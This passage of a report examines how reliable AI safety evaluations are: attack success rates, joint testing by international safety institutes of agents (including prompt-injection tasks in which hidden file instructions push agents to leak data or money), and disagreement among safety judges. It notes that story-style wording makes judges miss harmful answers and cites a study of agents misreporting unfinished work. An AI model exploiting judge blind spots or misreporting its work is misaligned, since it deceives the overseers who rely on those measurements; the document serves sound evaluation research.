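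These figures probably overstate the effect of the wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not separate the effect of an alteration from ordinary variation between runs. They also chose the worst result in each group and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less stable.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on scores on questions from the American law school entrance exam. Across 1,037 questions, none of eight models scored significantly differently with no special prompt, with instructions to act as an expert, or with a fixed answer format. Scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points in every comparison. However, the leading models answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a prompt to help or hurt. The prompts were also cleanly written.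 Good models probably now cope well with a sensible change of wording but less well with messy typing.

All of these tests measure whether a model knows the answer, while a safety test measures whether it refuses. *EvalSafetyGap* calls prompt sensitivity in safety tests "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". Beyer and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the set-up matters. They ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B several times, each time changing a detail of the software, such as the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

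| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Template recommended by Meta, the developer | 77% |
| Default template in a widely used software library | 85% |
| Meta's template, with the model at lower numerical precision | 71% |
| No standing instructions before the request | 47% |

A competent tester could reasonably choose any of the first three set-ups, which Beyer and colleagues describe as genuine attempts to do the job properly. Some of the smaller gaps could be chance, because safety tests often use only a few hundred requests, but the drop to 47% is too large to be chance. Such mistakes are also hard to spot. In another test, mishandling a single invisible space lowered the attack's success rate by 28%.

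### What an attack success rate leaves out

Two testers who use the same software and settings may still be measuring different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Both survival rates could be accurate, but they measure different quantities.

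Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in published comparisons of attacks. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B. The researchers had generated one answer per request for the older method but 392 for their own, and in effect counted a success if any of the 392 was harmful. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore shows very little about which method works better.

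The number of attempts also changes how other settings affect the result. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of temperature and related settings. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% under nearly all the combinations, but the rate of getting at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% however many attempts the tester makes. At a high temperature, suppose every request succeeds a fifth of the time. The rate for single answers is still 20%, but the chance that a request fails 49 times in a row is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 1 in 56,000, so the rate for 49 attempts is nearly 100%. A company that tests single answers could truthfully say that raising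 the temperature made no difference to its model's safety, even though a regulator that makes 49 attempts would find a large one.

Repeated attempts can make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times without using any attack method, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Other researchers had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request. The two groups used different judge models, so the five-point gap may not reflect a real difference, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60%.

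The choice of requests matters just as much. The 160 requests were supposed to break the rules that AI companies set for their users. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no attack at all, but some requests were fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category for political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The original researchers had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models were failing to enforce the policy, but a model that was simply being helpful would get the same score.

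Testers who name the same collection may still use different requests. Beyer and colleagues found studies that used as few as 40 or 50 requests from larger collections, often without properly explaining how they chose them. Studies also differ in how much computation an attack can use and how long an answer the model can write before it is graded.

An attack success rate is therefore incomplete without at least:

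- the model, including its version, precision, template, standing instructions and sampling settings;
- the exact requests, and whether the rate is meant to apply only to them or to harmful requests more generally;
- the attack and the effort allowed for it;
- the number of attempts, and whether the tester counts each one or only whether any succeeded;
- the length of answer allowed;
- the definition of a harmful answer, and who or what applied it.

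Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they publish. A tester who keeps a record of every attempt can recalculate the rate under someone else's definition. Chouldechova and colleagues could not do this for the studies they examined, so they had to run new experiments. A regulator in a legal dispute might not be able to do the same, because it might no longer have access to the same model.

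### November 2024: three institutes test one model

Government testers met the same difficulties the first time they tested a model together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes, all members of a new international network, each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They wanted to find out how joint testing could work, so they used public tests of ability that the model was likely to do well on. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores for two of the tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up.

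| Institute | GSM8K, at first | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of the three scores | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US had used the same eight examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and records and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and in their limits on the length of the reasoning. A model that runs out of space before it reaches its answer gets the problem wrong, even if its reasoning was good. After the institutes dealt with these differences, Singapore's score rose to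 96.2.

The model hadn't changed, so the missing 6.3 points came from a measurement error. If Singapore had tested alone, it might well have published 89.9, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt it. Catching such errors is the main benefit of having several laboratories test the same thing. After the correction, Singapore and the US agreed to within 0.2 points. The UK's result remained about 1.5 points lower, possibly because its test used different worked examples.

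On SQuAD2.0, by contrast, the scores differed because the institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways to see how much prompting mattered. The UK gave basic instructions without examples, and Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples. The US gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's, though neither institute had made a mistake. The UK had measured roughly how the model performs with little help, and the US had measured something closer to its best performance.

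The plus-or-minus figures do not reflect these differences. The network does not define them and gives none for Singapore. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems. Treating them as a random sample of such problems gives a standard error of 0.6 points for the UK's score and 0.5 for the US score, which matches the published figures. If the published figures are standard errors of this kind, they describe how much each score might change with a different set of problems. The institutes presumably all used the same problems, so the choice of problems cannot explain why their scores differed.

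The scores varied much more between institutes than these figures suggest. Before debugging, the standard deviation between institutes was about six times the UK's published figure on GSM8K and more than ten times on SQuAD2.0. The British result of 73.3 ± 0.4 gave readers no reason to expect that a competent American laboratory would report 82.7.

Three institutes are too few to measure the disagreement well. The method used for the four laboratories in the invented round robin gives a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of about 2.5 to 30 points on SQuAD2.0. On GSM8K, it gives 1.8 to 21 points before debugging and 0.5 to 5.5 afterwards. These intervals overlap, so the standard deviations alone do not prove that debugging helped. The better evidence is that the institutes found specific faults and the scores changed when they fixed them.

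One lesson the network drew was that institutes should settle more of their methods before testing, and it suggested preregistering experiments. The US also tested the model in 14 languages, but no other institute repeated those tests, so there were no other results to compare with.

### February 2025: one institute runs the tests

In its second exercise, the network avoided most of the disagreement by having one institute do most of the testing. Singapore ran safety tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Speakers of each language at the other institutes then reviewed the answers and the verdicts of an automatic grader. The UK ran separate cybersecurity tests. For these, the members had agreed on all the prompts and a common software framework in advance, which saved the time they had previously spent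 reconciling results.

Australia repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japan repeated them in Japanese, to see whether running the model on different systems changed the results. The published scores come from a single run in each language, after trial runs in three languages gave consistent totals. The reviewers disagreed about some answers despite detailed guides, and the network concluded that it needed better grading criteria.

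### July 2025: agents in nine languages

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a database to carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity.

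The institutes prepared 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including French and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send away private data or money. In a third group, the request was ordinary but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password. Singapore again ran the main tests. Speakers of each language decided whether the agent had behaved safely, and two judge models graded the same records.

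The larger of the two agents, Model A, behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller Model B in 14% to 35%. Model A generally did better in English than in the other languages, but Model B did not, passing about 24% of tasks in English and 35% in French. Neither model showed a consistent pattern between languages across the types of task. Small differences between languages mean little because there were only 156 tasks and the institutes published a single run. For example, Model A passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12 if the results in the two languages were independent.

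The gap between the judge models and the human annotators was larger than the gap between languages. Model C differed from the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In most languages, the judge models were more lenient than the humans. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question, as sometimes happened, the humans failed it for having started, but some judge models passed it because it had not finished.

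Even human annotators disagreed about what counted as a pass, for example when an agent sent someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some readily marked difficult cases as "not applicable", while others always chose a pass or a fail. The results also give two different figures for Model A's pass rate in English, 57% in the section on Farsi and 60% in the section on French, possibly because the French team left out the tasks marked "not applicable", which would make the denominator smaller.

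South Korea separately tested Model A at 11 temperatures between 0 and 1, with five runs at each, and found that temperature had no significant effect on safety. France tried another model and a different prompt for the judge.

### Changing one setting at a time

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia studied the settings directly by giving two open models, E and F, 119 practice tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. They agreed on standard settings, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed particular settings and kept the others fixed, except that the tests of different prompts all used a temperature of 1.0.

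Most of the changes had little effect. Removing a tool made no significant difference, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing. Model E had used up its whole token allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder tasks, but it was mostly repeating itself, and doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. In the 2024 pilot, the length limit had cut off reasoning that was heading toward the right answer. A tester cannot tell whether a limit is preventing correct answers without trying more than one.

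Seah and colleagues also report no significant effect from changing the agent's instructions. On the easier set of tasks, Model E's average success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one alternative prompt, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with another. Even with ten attempts per task, the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out chance, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds that instructions don't matter. A drop of five or six points could easily decide whether a model passes a test.

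Temperature affected one of the models, but the published accounts disagree about which. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F did not. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's summary. The detailed analysis is more convincing. Model E's average score on the easier tasks fell by about 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15. Model F had two further settings that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, which would explain why temperature mattered less. Someone probably swapped the labels in the key findings, so a laboratory that followed the summary would take extra care over the wrong model's temperature.

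The number of attempts affected results on these tasks, as it does attack success rates. On the easier set, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so for 39. Their scores would therefore depend heavily on whether the tester averaged the attempts or counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Running more attempts made the average more certain up to about five, but further attempts helped little.

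Faults in the test caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A search of the records found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, and a more capable agent might have worked around many of the faults. Still, a second laboratory with a working internet connection could have got a higher score from the same model on the same tasks.

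### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

In June 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), which came much closer to a real comparison between laboratories. It describes 12 office tasks in which an agent could leak sensitive data without anyone attacking it. In one, the agent has to send another company a meeting summary, using notes that also discuss whether to sue that company.

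Each institute wrote six of the tasks, and both ran all 12. They used the same three agent models, the same written criteria and the same judge model, with ten runs per task for each agent. But they built their testing software separately. In Singapore's version, another model played the user in an ordinary conversation, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. The institutes kept these differences to see whether they would affect the findings.

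| Tasks written by | Agent | Fully correct and safe: Singapore's runs | Fully correct and safe: Korea's runs | Fully safe: Singapore's runs | Fully safe: Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
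| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that the results show "the difficulty of reproducibility". The two institutes' rates of fully correct and fully safe runs are within 5 percentage points of each other in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, which succeeded in 35 of 60 runs at one institute and 21 of 60 at the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time in a single comparison, although it is more likely to produce one somewhere among six.

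The safety results agreed better than that gap suggests. Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so nearly all the disagreement was about whether it had done the job correctly. The share of fully safe runs differs by no more than 7.5 points in any pair, well within what chance would produce with 50 to 60 runs each. This is encouraging for efforts to measure safety in different laboratories.

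The scoring method probably exaggerated the gap between Singapore's and Korea's results for Model B. A run counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion for correctness. Suppose a task has ten independent criteria, and the agent meets each one 95% of the time in one laboratory and 90% in another. It will meet all ten in about 60% of runs in the first and 35% in the second. Model B met 91.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 85.6% in Korea's. A regulator who wants laboratories to agree would do better to use the share of criteria met, but that score would count sending a customer's password to a stranger as just one missed criterion among many.

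The agreement on safety calls for caution for two reasons. First, the judge ignored a safety criterion if the agent never reached the relevant step, since an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it. On Singapore's tasks, this removed 2.1% of the safety criteria for Model A in Singapore's runs but 12.8% in Korea's, so the two institutes were not judging quite the same behaviour. Second, both institutes used the same judge model, so if it consistently missed a certain kind of leak, it would have missed it in both countries. However, people who checked a sample of the verdicts agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's, probably because most of the criteria were narrow factual questions.

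### Why these were not round robins

The institutes were mainly trying to learn how to test models, so it would be unfair to treat their exercises as failed attempts at a formal round robin. But a regulator could not use the results to decide how much disagreement between laboratories to allow for.

The most obvious problem is that so few laboratories compared scores: three institutes in the 2024 pilot and two in the Singapore–Korea test. In the exercises held between those two, one institute ran most of the safety tests. This is sensible for comparing languages, because differences between laboratories cannot affect the results, but it means that nobody measured those differences. The repeat tests by Australia and Japan in early 2025 came closest to checking another laboratory's results, and each country covered one language.

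The pilot also had no single written method fixed in advance. Its institutes made many of their own choices, then changed their programs after comparing scores. They had good reasons, but laboratories that can see each other's results tend to look for mistakes in whichever one stands out and stop once they agree. The standard deviation of 0.9 points on GSM8K therefore measures how closely three institutes agreed after working together to remove their differences. A company's laboratory and a regulator's would more likely disagree by something like the original 3.4 points, because neither would normally see the other's code before reporting. Sharing software makes agreement easier still, but any error in it affects all the laboratories equally.

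Outsiders cannot repeat most of the later work either. The institutes named the models in the first two exercises but called those in the third Models A to F, and Singapore and South Korea also withheld the names of their models in 2026. Even the open model in the pilot was not necessarily identical everywhere it was tested. The network listed a model's exact version, its numerical precision and the computers that run it among the details that can change a score.

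None of the exercises had a pass mark, so no company stood to lose anything and nobody had to decide which result was right. If the law had required a score of at least 95 on GSM8K, Singapore would have failed Llama 3.1 at first, with 89.9, and passed it after changing its program. The US would have passed it both times. The UK would have failed it with 94.8, and Meta could have pointed to the two other government laboratories that had passed the same model.

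## Disagreement among the graders of safety tests

An attack success rate depends on who or what grades the answers, because there is no answer key for harmfulness. School mathematics problems do have right answers, which is how the three institutes in the 2024 pilot could see that Singapore's program was marking correct answers as wrong.

### Four kinds of grader

The cheapest grader to run is a keyword rule, a program that searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, and anyone can see the reason for that verdict. But it counts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, and an answer that apologises and then fully complies as a refusal.

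A trained classifier learns from answers that people have labelled. Researchers now often build one by further training a small language model. Classifiers can make mistakes on text unlike their training examples. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one that flagged answers containing no words.

A tester can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions for grading. This is quick to set up, but the grades then depend partly on how the instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the same grading requests for 25 judge models, and the models were less consistent with their own grades on all four types of task.

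Human graders are the usual standard for checking the other graders, but they are too slow and expensive to read every answer in a large test.

Researchers choose freely among these graders. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judge models, distributed with the HarmBench and StrongREJECT collections of harmful requests, on the same 5.27 million answers. The attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, although all four models tested were variants of one original.

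### Where reasonable graders part

Many disputed answers comply only partly with the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, used a scale from 1 (a refusal with reasons) to 5 (full compliance) and counted level 3 and above as harmful. A level 2 answer may give incomplete information and a level 3 answer may give incomplete instructions, so two careful readers could easily disagree about whether the same answer counts as harmful. In *SALSA* (2026), four annotators agreed least about harmfulness when the answers engaged only partly with the request.

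Graders can also disagree about answers that comply with a harmful request but are useless, such as a malicious program that doesn't run. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts such an answer as harmful because it grades whether the model tried to comply. A grader who asks whether the answer would help a criminal would call it harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research that uses the second definition and counts instructions that were flagged as harmful but that the model made up as false alarms. Both definitions are reasonable. The first measures whether training the model to refuse has worked, and the second measures danger to the public.

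Graders sometimes disagree because the request is ambiguous. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes a chatbot that, when asked about the Black Lives Matter movement, declined to say it was in favour and called for more careful thinking and less confrontation. One annotator called the answer harmful and another found it acceptable, a disagreement that a more careful reading would not have settled.

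### How far people agree with one another

Two people who graded answers by tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually report agreement beyond chance. A common statistic is Cohen's **kappa**:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two people each call half of 100 answers harmful and give the same verdict on 75. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.50. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures for larger groups.

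Published figures for people grading harm range widely:

- In *Code Red!* (2025), three of the authors graded 1,000 answers about programming after discussing the labels and choosing examples. Their kappas were 0.91 to 0.95.
- In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators followed written guidelines for 3,000 answers and reached 0.83.
- In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), annotators reached 0.607 at first and 0.706 after discussing the answers they disagreed about most.
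- In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a second round of annotation on 400 items gave 0.50.

Graders evidently agree more when they settle the definitions first. But agreement among three colleagues who have talked through their examples is like one laboratory getting the same result when it repeats its own test. Their kappa is little evidence of whether another team, using its own definitions, would give the same verdicts.

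Two rounds of grading can also produce similar totals while disagreeing on many individual items. The two rounds in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* found 162 and 170 harmful items, but a kappa of 0.50 implies that they agreed on only about 70% of the sample. This disagreement would hardly affect a regulator that relied on the total, but a company disputing the verdict on one answer would have a good chance of finding a grader who agreed with it.

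Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers get the same label. If two people each call only 10 of 100 answers harmful, chance agreement is 82%, so agreeing on 90 answers gives a kappa of just 0.44. This might help explain a result in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), where 17 people rated harm on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 overall but only 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most requests. But this can't be the whole explanation. A follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), reports attack success rates below 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 4% to 7% for GPT-4o, yet the graders agreed best about GPT-4o, with an alpha of 0.82.

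The follow-up also shows how a change of graders can complicate comparisons over time. Attacks on a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 19% to 20% of the time. The team used 17 annotators for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, so at least part of the panel had changed. The newer Claude also refused outright much less often, which suggests a real change in the model, but readers could not have told from the success rates alone whether the model had become more compliant or the panel stricter.

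Judge models disagree with one another too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three safety judges and found kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others but more about chemical and radiological weapons. Changing the judge can therefore change both how many answers a test flags and which kinds of harm it detects.

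### People check 6,642 flagged answers

Developers usually validate a judge model by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of answers, and they often report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, tested whether that agreement holds when someone is attacking the model being judged, which is when researchers use judges most.

The researchers gave four open models 100 requests from HarmBench, both directly and with four automated attacks. StrongREJECT's judge screened the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, labelled the other 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

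People found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it reports that the counts fall steadily from level 1 to level 5, which is possible only if most of the answers were harmless.

The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and HarmBench's classifier) on 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Many of the judges scored close to that. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not solve the problem.

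*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes a judge's errors to three differences between the answers it learned from and those it has to grade. Attacks can make a model produce distorted text, each model writes in its own style, and some subjects are harder to grade than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, is probably harder to recognise than explicit violence. These differences also interact. HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

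The title overstates the result, because the study included only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. A normal test contains many plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals, 78 look harmful but are not, and 22 are harmful. A judge that grades every refusal correctly and 55% of the other answers correctly has an overall accuracy of 95.5%. But it flags about 47 answers, about 35 of them harmless, and so reports an attack success rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2.2%. A judge can therefore do very well in validation and still give a badly wrong rate. Some of the apparent errors may also come from different definitions, since a judge trained to look for dangerous content will disagree with people who are grading the model's willingness to comply.

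False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in the study tried each request up to 10,000 times. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000 harmless answers, and the usual scoring would then count the attack as a success. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers accounted for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

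One proposed remedy is to collect several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is really harmful. Another is to multiply the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. This removes false alarms from the rate but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed.

The researchers also released ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, where average accuracy rises to 70%. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the requests using the same results. Leaving out requests that are hard to grade is also like testing a vacuum cleaner empty, since those requests may be the ones that involve subtle harms. A companion set for developers who want to improve their judges, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers that at least three of the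 four judges got wrong.

Combining the judges' verdicts did not solve the problem, because the judges shared some errors. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

### The same content, told as a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated one cause of error by changing only the style of the answers. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person who relabelled the new versions without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether an answer was harmful.

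| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | Harmless answers flagged: original | Harmless answers flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The largest change was 24 percentage points, or 12 answers out of 50, for HarmBench's classifier. That is too large to be due to chance, though some of the smaller changes could be. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

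Three of the judges were more lenient overall with answers written as stories, missing more harmful answers and raising fewer false alarms. If half of a model's answers were harmful, HarmBench's classifier would label about 55% of all its answers harmful in the original style and 39% as stories. A company could lower its model's score by 16 points, even unintentionally, by training it to write differently, without making it any safer.

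### Verdicts that change on identical input

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same item. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at a temperature of zero. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) repeats the figure and specifies that it comes from comparing two calls on identical input. The judge was grading database code that a model had translated from one system to another, so the figure doesn't measure how often a safety judge would change its verdict.

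Most other estimates at temperature zero are lower and depend heavily on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two OpenAI models, which rose to 13.3% and 13.9% at a temperature of 1. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on standard comparisons of chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one collection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The rate for the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed.

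These judges mostly chose the better of two answers, which may produce more close calls than a safety verdict. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge for a task closer to safety grading, sorting agents' reports by whether they admitted, omitted or misstated unfinished work. The judge graded each of 774 runs eight times. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so two verdicts would disagree on less than 5% of runs. The disagreements were concentrated on the distinction behind the paper's main finding.

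Changes in individual outcomes between identical runs largely cancel out in the total score. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an identical comparison changed 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Using a different judge moved the overall score by up to four points. Repeating the grading can therefore reduce a judge's inconsistency but not its bias.

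Repeating the grading also helps little when an answer is disputed. Suppose a judge rates an answer harmful 60% of the time. A single call gives the less common verdict 40% of the time, and a majority vote of five calls still gives it about 32% of the time.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the total. The true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The observed rate combines both:

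observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

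Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones. The true rate is

(0.12 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.049, or about 4.9%

Most of the flagged answers are then false alarms, because harmless answers are so much more common. If the false positive rate is 4% instead, the same reading gives

(0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.093, or about 9.3%

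With a legal limit of 5%, the model would pass in one case and fail in the other, so the regulator would need to know the false positive rate precisely. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 answers by hand for any new attack or defence. A sample that size should reveal a judge that has broken down, but it is far too small for this correction. If a judge flags 8 of 100 harmless answers, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 4% to 15%, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to nearly 10%. Estimating the false positive rate to within one percentage point would take about 2,800 harmless answers with reliable human labels.

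The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, shows how well the judge separates harmful answers from harmless ones. A small J magnifies every error in the other figures. Calculated from the results of Eiras and colleagues, J was 0.84 for LlamaGuard 3 on the original answers but only 0.40 for ShieldGemma. With ShieldGemma, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would therefore become an error of 2.5 points in the corrected rate.

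Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe a method that needs fewer human labels. They estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. The resulting estimates are slightly biased but vary less. That tradeoff is sensible for a researcher, but a company that failed by a narrow margin could object that the bias may have caused its failure.

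### One correction for two models

Eiras and colleagues found that a judge's error rates can change with a model's style of writing, so a correction based on one measurement of those rates may not be accurate for every model.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two models have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The observed rates are nevertheless 46% for model A and 60% for model B. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the rates for B are 90% and 30%. Correcting A's score with A's error rates gives 50%, as it should. Using A's error rates for B gives

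(0.60 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.73, or 73%

The correction has widened a false gap from 14 points to 23. The same can happen when comparing two attacks on one model if one attack tends to produce garbled text that triggers false alarms. As a real example of such errors, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that both judges in that study often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

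*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows, using exam questions with known answers, that a judge model's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, and the true difference lay well outside the confidence interval. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

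Applying the formula to each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies mainly on human labels for each model's answers, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model and weakening the conclusion when J is low or differs between models. This judge was unusually poor. Better safety judges have a much higher J, so their corrections should be less extreme. Even so, a regulator would need human labels for each model it tested, which removes much of the saving from using a judge model.

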